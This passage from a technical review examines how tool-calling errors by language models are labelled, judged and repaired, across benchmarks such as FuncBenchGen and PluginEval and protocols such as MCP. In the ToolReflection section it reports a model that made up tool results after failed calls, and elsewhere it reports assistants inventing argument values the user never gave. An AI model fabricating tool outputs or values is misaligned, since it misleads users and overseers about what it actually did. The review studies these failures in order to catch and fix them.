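Only Hamad and colleagues have a separate label, Premature Invocation, for values that the model doesn't have yet. It covers values that the user hasn't given, as when an assistant searches for a bus from Vancouver to Seattle on a date it made up. Premature Invocation was the most common error that their trained model found in Claude 3 Sonnet's turns. The other three schemes put unknown and incorrect values together, so all 6,054 of GPT-5's faulty calls in FuncBenchGen would get the same label.

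FuncBenchGen has no class for unsuitable tools, so its four checks would have missed most of GPT-4o's errors on multi-turn Berkeley tasks but few of its errors on NESTFUL. Huang and colleagues counted 76 errors by GPT-4o on the Berkeley tasks, of which 70 were unsuitable tools and six were wrong values. On NESTFUL, they counted 35 errors: four unsuitable tools, ten invented names, seven wrong parameter names and 14 wrong values.

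A taxonomy that has no label for a mistake can still count it under another label. Kokane and colleagues found that the most common error was making too few calls, which happened either because a model answered only the first part of a request or because it confused similar functions. For example, a model might search patents by title when it should have used a function that searches by title and date. The needed call is then missing, so choosing the wrong function counts as making too few calls.

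A missing call isn't always a mistake. In tests by Choi and colleagues, GPT-5 used a tool on only 3.9% of the mathematics problems when the application offered just the intended tools, but it got 99.2% of the answers right because it could do the calculations itself. In FuncBenchGen, a model can't work out the answers without calling the functions, because their outputs are random.

Hamad and colleagues report that an inspection of 100 conversations found no errors outside their eight types. However, the assistant received a correct history before every turn, so it could not get stuck repeating a call. Like FuncBenchGen's claim to be exhaustive, this result depends partly on which errors can occur in the test.

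### One label or several

A single label can leave out the more serious of two errors. Hamad and colleagues give an example labeled as a wrong optional argument, in which the assistant searches only for direct buses, although the user didn't ask for that. The call also swaps the departure city and the destination, which are required arguments, but the label doesn't cover this error.

When a failure can have several labels, the categories overlap, sometimes heavily. Kokane and colleagues score each error type separately from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning fewer errors. Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, scored 0.10 for format and 0.20 for function names, which implies format errors in 90% of steps and invented names in 80%. If each step contains one call, at least 70% of steps had both errors. This is odd, because a program normally has to parse a call before it can look up the function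 name.

These scores also make models that stop early look more accurate than they are. Kokane and colleagues describe the scores as the share of calls without a given error, but their formula divides the number of errors by the maximum number of steps allowed. If a model may take ten steps but makes only two calls, both to invented functions, it scores 0.8 for function names instead of 0.

Giving failures multiple labels also lets researchers study which errors occur together. For each pair of labels, Choi and colleagues calculated how often failures with one label also had the other. Llama 3-8B's tool selection errors were fairly isolated when it had only the intended tools, but occurred alongside nearly all other types of error when it had only tools from other problems. Choi and colleagues suggest that tool selection errors had then become part of a broader breakdown.

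A simpler explanation is that annotators may apply the tool selection label to most failures, because once the intended tools are gone, almost any call uses a tool meant for another problem. A label that common will appear alongside every other label, even if the errors are unrelated. Comparing each figure with the label's overall frequency would show whether the errors are linked.

### PluginEval's results

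*PluginEval* measures calls made when none was needed, which the other four schemes don't label separately. It contains 3,000 queries in Chinese for 63 tools. In 2,500 of them, the model has to call one or more tools. The other 500 look as if they might need a tool, but the model shouldn't call it, for example because the request goes beyond what the tool can do.

The scoring combines a rule with a language model. First, the names of the tools the model called must exactly match those in the gold calls. GPT-5.2 then compares the arguments of the matching calls and decides whether they mean the same thing. Each failed query gets one main label:

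- **Missed call:** a required tool is missing from the model's calls.
- **Parameter error:** the model called the right tool, but an argument has the wrong meaning.
- **Unneeded call:** the model called a tool on one of the 500 queries where it shouldn't have.

The first three results below are shares of the 2,500 queries that need a tool, and unneeded calls are a share of the 500 that don't. The last column is calculated from the published rates, as explained below.

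| Model | Fully correct | Missed call | Parameter error | Unneeded call | Parameter errors where no call was missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.6% | 14.0% | 18.5% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 17.7% | 17.4% | 18.6% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.9% | 18.3% | 18.8% | 28.9% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 54.8% | 24.3% | 20.9% | 24.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 33.7% | 17.1% | 33.2% | 25.8% |

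GPT-5.4's low rate of parameter errors is misleading. Each failure gets only one main label, so a query with both a missing tool call and a wrong argument presumably counts as a missed call. A model that misses many calls then has fewer queries left that can count as parameter errors. Among queries where it called every required tool, GPT-5.4 had the second-highest rate of parameter errors.

"Missed call" also covers queries where the model calls the wrong tool. A query that needs `search_tours` counts as a missed call if the model instead calls `find_restaurant` or an invented `search_excursions`. "Unneeded call" excludes extra calls on queries that do need a tool.

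Parameter errors fall into three subtypes, based on the judge's explanations. Temporal errors, such as a wrong date or period, were the most common for every model, affecting 8.0% to 10.4% of the queries that need a tool. Missing arguments affected 3.7% to 5.8%, and other incorrect values affected 3.7% to 5.4%.

Temporal errors may lead by this much partly because the judge is instructed to be strict about time but to accept alternative names and formats. For example, if the reference gives only 12 May, a call that searches from 12 to 14 May counts as wrong, even though its results would include the right day.

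The share of easy queries also had a large effect on the results. When the mix changed from 40% easy, 40% medium and 20% hard queries to 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard, Claude Opus 4.6's share of fully correct queries rose to 82.3%. GPT-5.4's rate of unneeded calls fell from 33.2%, the highest of the five models, to 4.2%, the lowest.

The change in difficulty can't fully explain that drop. Even the share of hard queries fell only by half, so if GPT-5.4's error rate at each level had stayed the same, its overall rate could have fallen by half at most, but it fell by seven eighths. The queries that need no tool must also have differed in some other way between the two sets, so the comparison of models on unneeded calls is unreliable.

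### How reliable is the judge?

Three people reviewed 300 of the judge's labels in *PluginEval*:

| Judge's label | Cases | Share that each reviewer confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 95%, 99%, 95% |
| Missed call | 50 | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Unneeded call | 50 | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Parameter error | 100 | 93%, 92%, 88% |
| All labels | 300 | 96.00%, 97.00%, 94.33% |

The overall agreement is high partly because the sample includes 100 missed and unneeded calls, which a program can label without a judge by comparing tool names. On the 200 cases that required a judgement about arguments, agreement was 94.0%, 95.5% and 91.5%.

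The judge makes enough mistakes to affect comparisons between models. It labeled 18.5% of Claude Opus 4.6's queries as having parameter errors. If 7% to 12% of those labels are wrong, as the reviewers' answers suggest, the true rate would be 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points lower. Errors that the judge marked as correct would raise the rate again. Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 are within 1.7 points of one another, so their order on parameter errors could easily be wrong.

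The audit's reviewers checked whether each failure was a parameter error, but the published results don't show whether they also checked the subtype, so the judge's labels are the only published evidence that temporal errors are the most common. The results also aren't broken down by model, so they don't show whether GPT-5.2 judged GPT-5.4, a model from the same company, more leniently than the others.

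Labels from a model trained for the task can be less reliable. Hamad and colleagues trained a model that found about 90% of artificial errors, but about one in five of its warnings was wrong. Some of its training labels may also have been wrong. The researchers inspected ten conversations for each error type and rewrote their instructions if more than one was faulty. They conclude that at most 10% of the labels were wrong, but a sample of ten is too small to establish that, because a type with 20% wrong labels would pass this check about 38% of the time.

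One of their printed explanations gives a wrong reason for a correct label. The user wants to travel from Vancouver to Seattle, but the assistant searches for buses from Tacoma to Vancouver. The explanation correctly reports an error in a required argument, but it says the departure city should be Seattle and overlooks the wrong destination. A program comparing the call with the correct one would have found both wrong cities.

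### When to use a rule and when to use a judge

Rules are easy to apply and repeatable, but checking values with them requires a correct and complete reference. In a separate audit of *PluginEval*, reviewers rejected 2.0% to 3.6% of the reference arguments they sampled, although the benchmark's builders had already verified them.

A judge can accept equivalent wordings and assess open-ended requests that have too many good answers to list. Without a reference, though, it may miss calls that run normally but do the wrong thing. Huang and colleagues tested whether models could recognise a mistake in the previous step of an attempt. GPT-4o scored 97.7% on invented tool names but 23.4% on unsuitable tools, where the best of the 14 models scored 36.9%. An invented name usually triggers an error message, whereas an unsuitable tool may return an ordinary result.

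Wrong values were easier to recognise in that test, probably because many of them also caused error messages. GPT-4o scored 86.2% on them. This is consistent with the lower agreement on parameter errors in *PluginEval*, where the judge has to compare meanings instead of reading an error message. Huang and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better.

*PluginEval* checked each proposed reference call against the schema and ran it. It also used language models to check whether the arguments matched the request and whether the result answered it. Removing this content validation raised the false-positive rate from 0% to 78%. Many calls that were valid and ran successfully had returned irrelevant results.

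The reviewers found problems in 3.3% to 3.7% of the finished benchmark's sampled cases, so the true false-positive rate is probably not 0%. The experiment may have treated the content checks' verdicts as the truth, in which case 78% is the share of accepted calls that those checks would have rejected. The experiment also measured how well the builders filtered proposed references, not how often the five tested models were wrong. Even so, the difference is large enough to show that running without an error is weak evidence that a call is right.

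An evaluator can combine the two methods, using a program to check names, schema breaches and exact repeats, and a judge only for values that differ from the reference. People then need to check a sample of the judge's decisions, preferably with enough cases of each error type to estimate how often the judge is wrong.

### What happens when categories merge

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) collected more than sixty named error categories from 27 papers about AI agents and grouped them into six clusters, including tool use, planning and safety. They acknowledge that other researchers might draw the boundaries differently. Broad clusters are reasonable for a survey of this size, but some remove distinctions that a developer would need.

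Albayaydh and colleagues merge invented function names with the Berkeley leaderboard's errors in the number of calls, on the grounds that both are failures to identify the right tool. But if a request needs one tour search and the model makes two, both calls can name `search_tours` correctly. If the model calls `search_excursions` once, the number of calls is right but the function doesn't exist. The Berkeley checker labels these errors separately, as `wrong_func_count` and `hallucinated_func_name`.

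The same loss of precision affects two figures in the synthesis. Albayaydh and colleagues report that models in function-calling mode made more errors in the number of calls than models that wrote calls as ordinary text, with averages of about 77.5 and 21. In the same sentence, they describe these figures as numbers of "incorrect calls", which a reader could easily take as a general measure of faulty calls. But an answer with one call too many has the wrong number of calls even if every other call in it is correct.

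The merger may also have influenced one of their conclusions. They write that tool-calling errors are concentrated in parameters and function names rather than in understanding the task. Yet Kokane and colleagues, whose benchmark is one of their main sources on tool use, found that making too few calls was the most common error, partly because models answered only part of the request. That finding is evidence against the conclusion, though it seems to support it if errors in the number of calls are counted as naming errors.

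## Running the checks on real tools and repairing the errors

FuncBenchGen can run all four checks because the program that runs them also wrote the tasks. A developer with real tools starts with less information:

| Check | What it needs | Does an ordinary application have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name resolution | the list of functions offered on that turn | yes |
| Schema conformance | the functions' schemas | yes |
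| Dataflow availability | a record of where each argument came from | only if the executor keeps one |
| Value consistency | a reference answer, a testable rule or a simulated state | sometimes in tests, rarely in live use |

The name lookup has to account for duplicate names. *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification of the Model Context Protocol connection standard, warns that names may be unique only within one server, so two servers can each offer a function called `search`. An application that combines their tools should add a prefix to the names or otherwise change them, and the executor then has to look up the new names.

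### Recording where values come from

*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey of ways to trace what agents do, says a record of a tool call should contain the tool, its schema, the argument values, the result and the later steps that used the result. If a result turns out to be wrong, a program can follow those later steps to find every call that depended on it.

Here is a sketch of an executor that records the origin of each argument:

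```
sources = values in the user's messages, tagged "user"

for each call, in order:
    for each argument:
        if it is a label for an earlier result:
            origin = that result
        else if its text appears in sources:
            origin = every source that contains it
        else if it matches a source after conversion:
            origin = that source, tagged "reformatted"
        else if it equals the schema's default:
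            origin = "default"
        else:
            origin = "none found"
    log the call and its origins
    run the call
    add the values in its result to sources
```

The text-matching steps follow the order in *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used similar rules to sort arguments by how they could have arisen. The paper's conversions cover letter case, spacing, dates, numbers and true-or-false values. In the tour example, `loc_4817` comes from the hotel lookup, and `2027-05-12` matches the user's "12 May 2027" after conversion. The mistyped `loc_4871` matches no source.

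The sketch starts from the value in the call, not from the variable that the parameter needs, so its counts wouldn't be comparable with FuncBenchGen's. It would accept `jolt=314` because 314 is in the prompt. To catch this, a developer would have to add a rule for each such parameter, for example that a `location_id` can come only from `find_hotel`.

Coincidental matches cause false approvals. For example, a naive search for `10` finds it inside `2010`. Ma and colleagues avoid this by rejecting a match if the number touches a letter, another digit or a decimal point, and they apply a similar rule to strings shorter than four characters. But a `2` for two adults can still match a two-star hotel. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) presents a defence against manipulated arguments. The defence links every fact needed to derive a value, including intermediate ones, to a passage in the request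 or a tool result, so a matching string elsewhere is not enough. However, string matching can't determine which facts a value depends on, because that requires understanding the task.

Long random identifiers make coincidences much rarer, and the protocol now relies more on identifiers. Model Context Protocol (2026) released a revision in July that made the protocol stateless, so a server can't use the connection to keep track of which shopping basket a user has open. Instead, it can return a handle such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model has to copy into every later call. The model may lose the handle or confuse it with another. The server can reject an invented handle by checking it against the ones it has issued, but it can't detect a real handle for the wrong basket if the user has access to both.

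Values the model legitimately computed, such as `18:00` for a taxi an hour after the tour, cause false alarms. The executor could try adding an hour to every known time, but the more calculations it tries, the more wrong values will match by chance. It's safer to have a function or a script do the arithmetic, because the log then contains the result.

An executor shouldn't reject every value without an origin. In Ma and colleagues' set of financial queries, 45% of such values were correct, compared with 97.5% of the values that appeared in the text shown to a judge. The 45% depends partly on how they made the wrong values, for instance by swapping a company's stock symbol for one from another query, so the share in live use could be quite different. There is even less reason to reject default values. In 630 requests based on the Berkeley tests, 77% of default values were correct, as were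 75% of the values visible in the request.

An executor can wrongly reject or wrongly accept a value that the user supplied. If a user types a booking number, the model doesn't need to look it up, so an executor that requires a lookup will reject a good call. But the user may have mistyped the number or switched to another booking since, so a value with a clear origin can still be wrong.

A cautious executor would block a call only if an identifier that must come from another function has no origin, and would flag other unexplained values for review. When a planned source contains no usable value, the data generator by Tian and colleagues substitutes another, tags it as a fallback and keeps the name of the original source. A live executor could tag fallbacks the same way if the model declared its sources, which would expose values invented after a failed lookup.

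### Testing values without a ready answer

An origin record can't show whether a known value is the right one. Live use has no reference answers or simulated state to compare the value with, so the simplest option is a rule, such as requiring the return date to be later than the departure date, but rules catch only the mistakes that someone anticipated.

A language model can also judge the value, but Ma and colleagues found that judges rely heavily on seeing the right answer in their input. In one case, a model copied the correct identifier for a rental car from a search result of 8,560 characters. The four judges saw only the first 1,000 characters, which didn't include the identifier, and all of them rejected it.

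To test this effect, the researchers built 257 cases in which an earlier result listed the right value among several wrong ones. They measured how often a judge scored a right value above a wrong one, where 50% is chance. When the right value was visible, the four judges did this 92% to nearly 100% of the time. When the right value was cut off and a wrong one remained visible, they did it 40% to 49% of the time.

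The remedy, DEREF, has a separate model read the full history without seeing the proposed argument, then write down the value it expects and where that value comes from. The judge reads this note before deciding. On multi-step travel tasks, the judges' scores rose from 63–79% to 83–95%.

A mistake in the note can also cause further errors. When the researchers replaced the right value in a note with a wrong one, acceptance of correct arguments fell by 15 to 57 points on two of the three benchmarks. An executor that uses this method should store the note with the error label so a person can check both.

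### Protocol errors and tool errors

The Model Context Protocol reports failed calls in two ways. A protocol error means that something was wrong with the request itself, such as an unknown tool name, or that the server failed. It replaces the result. A tool execution error arrives as an ordinary result with a flag, `isError`, set to true. For a bad location identifier, the tour server might return this:

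```json
{
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "No location loc_4871. Use find_hotel to get one."
  }],
  "isError": true
}
```

This difference affects whether the model sees the error. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, applications should pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself. They may also pass on protocol errors, but the specification describes recovery from those as less likely. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, the documentation for its TypeScript toolkit, goes further and describes a protocol error as a response the model never sees.

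FuncBenchGen's four classes would usually appear as follows:

| Class | What the server returns |
|---|---|
| Function Not Found | a protocol error for an unknown tool |
| Wrong Number of Inputs | a tool execution error, because the arguments fail validation |
| Value Not Yet Known | a tool execution error if the server rejects the invented value, otherwise an ordinary result |
| Incorrect Value | a tool execution error if the value breaks a rule, otherwise an ordinary result |

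A model that invents a function name may therefore get no explanation, although this is the easiest error to explain. The application can fix that by looking up the name before it contacts the server and, if the name doesn't exist, returning a message that lists the available names.

An earlier version of the specification listed "invalid arguments" as protocol errors but "invalid input data" as tool execution errors. In August 2025, *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025) proposed treating both as tool execution errors. Its example was a flight-booking tool whose schema could require the format dd/mm/yyyy but couldn't require a future date. According to the proposal, the code editor Cursor typically sent a date in 2024 and repeated the same call three times because it got no feedback on what was wrong. The current specification follows the proposal, which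 predicted more completed tasks but offered no measurements.

The flag can't replace the four checks. A tool execution error may also mean that an outside service was down, which isn't the model's mistake, and a wrong value that produces a plausible result raises no flag. The protocol also lets a server respond to missing information without reporting an error. The server can request a value that only the user knows, such as their GitHub username, and the application then repeats the call with the answer.

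### Restating the known values

Constrained decoding prevents most schema errors, and renaming tools can reduce invented names, but neither gives the model the right values. Maekawa and colleagues tested a simple repair for unknown and incorrect values. They had each function return all the values obtained so far, not just its own output.

Suppose that, in the task with four functions, the model calls `func_kel` correctly and then makes the faulty call `func_tov(mibe=572)`. If the output of `func_kel` is called `pilm` and that of `func_tov` is called `cuth`, the second result might look like this:

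```
cuth = 406
Known values: wosk = 314, pilm = 527, cuth = 406
```

The list adds no new information, and it includes wrong values without marking them. Here 406 is wrong, but it looks as reliable as the other two numbers.

With five required functions, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. Most of the other models improved too, but Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3 barely changed or did slightly worse. Maekawa and colleagues report a similar pattern with ten required functions.

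The comparison covers tasks with 0, 10, 20 or 40 connected distractors, with five graphs for each setting. If it used the same four depths as the main experiment, there were 80 attempts per condition. The percentages fit that total, since 50 of 80 is 62.5% and 65 of 80 is 81.3%. With only one depth there would be 20 attempts, and 62.5% of 20 isn't a whole number. GPT-5's starting score is lower than its 72.5% in the main results because those also include disconnected distractors, which lowered its score less.

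With 80 attempts, the 95% confidence intervals are about 52% to 72% without the list and 71% to 88% with it. The gain is about 19 percentage points, with an interval of 5 to 32, so it's unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain. This calculation treats all attempts as independent. If both conditions used the same graphs, comparing them graph by graph would give a more precise estimate.

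Flash didn't improve, probably because the list appears only in results. When Flash failed, it usually stopped almost at once, so it hardly encountered the list. This explanation can't apply to Qwen3, which made many calls.

Maekawa and colleagues conclude that reminders reduce errors in using variables. GPT-5's gain suggests that some of its failures came from how it handled values it already had, since the list contained no new information. But the list may have helped GPT-5 plan or match numbers to variable names, rather than remember the numbers. A task with five functions allows at most ten calls, so there are few numbers to remember, and Maekawa and colleagues note that recent models are good at finding values in long documents.

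The published results don't break down the errors after the repair, so they don't show whether Value Not Yet Known or Incorrect Value errors fell, or whether GPT-5 made fewer mistakes or just recovered from more of them. A useful follow-up would be to list only the names of the known variables. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from planning rather than from repeating the numbers.

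A developer can add the list with a small wrapper around each function. But real results are much longer than three digits. Repeating the 8,560-character car search result after every call would soon fill the model's input, so the wrapper would have to select the fields that later calls might need. It would also have to replace outdated values.

### Error messages and training on corrections

A model can repair a call using a specific error message if it knows how to use the message. In an example from the toolkit's documentation, a model asks for a note called `drafts`, and the server replies that no such note exists and lists the identifiers that do. The model can then choose a real identifier instead of inventing one, although it can still choose the wrong one.

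In *ToolReflection*, Polyakov, Alimova and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn to use error messages. They ran a model on existing tasks, collected its faulty calls, and made training examples that each contained a faulty call, the error message it produced and the correct call. They either trained the model further on these examples or added them to the original data and trained again from the start.

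Their main test had 89 requests for five real tools, including unit conversion and flight schedules. In its harder version, the tool descriptions contained no example calls. The model, based on Vicuna-13B from 2023, had three attempts at each request:

| Training | Correct on first attempt | Correct by last attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| With more varied tools | 40.4% | 40.4% |
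| Further training on corrections | 33.6% | 57.3% |
| Corrections mixed in from the start | 44.9% | 62.9% |

The models without correction training saw the error messages and had two more chances, but their success rates didn't change. With corrections mixed into training from the start, the model solved 40 requests on the first attempt and 16 more by the last. Current models probably need less training to use error messages, so the results are better evidence that this skill is valuable than that the training is still useful today.

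The kind of error made a large difference:

| Error that produced a message | Share corrected |
|---|---|
| Code that a program couldn't parse, or an invented tool name | 93% |
| Missing, unknown or wrongly typed parameters | 57% |
| Wrong parameter values | 46% |
| Meaningless output | 0% |

The invented names and missing parameters correspond to FuncBenchGen's first two classes. Wrong values were harder to repair because the error message often didn't help. It did help in one unit conversion, where the function accepted `Pa` but not `Pascals` and the message included the required form.

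Some wrong values produced no error message. A model looking for the Rue de l'Église in Paris left out the city and got the coordinates of a street with the same name in Boësses. Training on corrections can't repair such calls, and their share of final calls rose from 9% to 12%. With 89 requests, that's about three more calls, so the rise could be chance.

Silent errors were a bigger problem in a test with 100 requests that needed several dependent calls. Success rose only from 13% to 17%. In 45% of cases, the model failed without getting an error message, for example by skipping the first function and making up the input for the next. In another 28%, it got a message but didn't recover. It recognised the error each time, but often wrote a new call and then made up the result.

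### Feedback from a critic

A critic model can comment on a call that produced no error message. Hamad and colleagues placed their trained critic, ToolCritic, between an assistant and the user. It inspected every response and, if it found one of its eight error types, sent an explanation to the assistant, which had one chance to revise. The researchers compared this with giving no feedback, asking the assistant to correct itself, and sending only a general description of the error type.

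These are the shares of conversations in which the assistant made every necessary call correctly and no unnecessary calls that would change something, such as a booking:

| Assistant | No feedback | Self-correction | General description | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 14.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 27.9% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.4% | 6.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.5% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 10.2% |

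Claude's success rate nearly doubled with full explanations. Its share of incorrect actions, meaning calls that would change something, fell from 55.7% to 46.3%. The Llama results are too unstable to interpret because each condition had only two runs and the standard deviation of the success rate was as large as the average.

Hamad and colleagues suggest that a general description of the error may be enough to correct a premature call, since the assistant can then ask for more information. For a wrong argument, the description must also identify which argument is wrong. This explanation fits the gap between the last two columns, but the published results don't separate the gains by error type, so they don't test it directly.

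In a separate review of 100 conversations with Claude, full feedback corrected 26.7% of responses and improved another 26.7%. More than half of Claude's conversations still failed the automatic test, partly because one wrong call fails the whole conversation.

Two features of the test probably make the critic look more useful than it would be elsewhere. The assistant received a correct history before every turn, so errors couldn't build up. The critic was also trained on conversations that used the same set of tools, and Hamad and colleagues don't claim that it works with new tools. The critic adds a model call to every turn, plus another whenever it reports an error.

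### Abstaining when the model is unsure

An application can also withhold a doubtful call. In *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026) ask a model the same question two to five times and measure how much its calls differ. A small classifier uses these differences to determine whether the application runs the call or answers "I don't know".

They score the results with a formula that punishes wrong calls:

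IDK score = (correct calls − incorrect calls) / all calls

A correct call scores 1, a wrong call −1 and an abstention 0. Suppose a model makes 70 correct calls and 30 wrong ones, for an average score of 0.40. If the filter withholds 15 wrong calls and 5 correct ones, the score rises to (65 − 15) / 100 = 0.50, although the model completes five fewer requests. The filter doesn't repair any calls, but it's worth using if a wrong call does more harm than making no call.

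The tests used three small open models with three to four billion parameters. These are some results for Llama-3.2-3B when the classifier could use the text of the calls, the token probabilities and the model's internal activations:

| Test | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Python functions | 0.710 | 0.743 |
| Several functions and several calls | 0.320 | 0.490 |
| No suitable function | 0.025 | 0.229 |
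| Calls from a separate dataset, APIGen | 0.342 | 0.541 |

The APIGen result is the most convincing because the Berkeley evaluation overlapped with the training data. Broecker and colleagues trained the classifier on functions and answers from the Berkeley tests, with new questions written by another model, and then evaluated it on some of the same tests. The classifier had therefore already seen many of those functions and expected calls, though not the exact questions.

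Many commercial models provide only the text they generate. With text alone, the APIGen score rose to 0.453, but the score on simple Python functions fell from 0.710 to 0.685.

The filter can't detect a model that is consistently wrong. In one example, the user wanted the average of a list of decimal numbers, and the model wrote a list of whole numbers in all five calls. Conversely, harmless variation, such as writing the same formula as `3x^2` and `3*x^2`, can look like uncertainty. Converting arguments to a standard form before comparing them would help.

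Abstaining works better for single calls than for long chains. If an executor withholds a required call in FuncBenchGen, the model still lacks the value it needs. The executor would have to report what was missing and let the model try again.

### Passing values in code

If the model writes code, the whole task with four functions takes three lines:

```python
a = func_kel(wosk=314)
b = func_tov(mibe=a)
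print(func_ruz(hane=a, jolt=b))
```

The model never copies 527 or 190, so it can't swap their digits. Using `b` too early causes a `NameError`, so one form of Value Not Yet Known that would otherwise be silent produces an error message the model can use to correct it.

A model that writes its calls as code can still choose the wrong variable. `func_ruz(hane=a, jolt=a)` runs without an error, and so would GPT-5's ninth call if it were written as code, even though it used a distractor's output in place of a required one. The model can also write a number such as 314 directly instead of calling the function that returns the right value.

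With real tools, writing the program also requires knowing which fields a result contains. Under the Model Context Protocol, a developer can describe these fields in an output schema, and the server's structured results must conform to it. Output schemas are optional, and without one the model may have to guess a field name or run the first function separately to see what it returns.

Running FuncBenchGen's tasks in Python, with variables holding the numbers, would test the repair and help explain GPT-5's errors. If GPT-5 mainly loses track of numbers, its success rate should rise sharply. If it mainly misreads which output belongs to which parameter, it would make the same mistakes.
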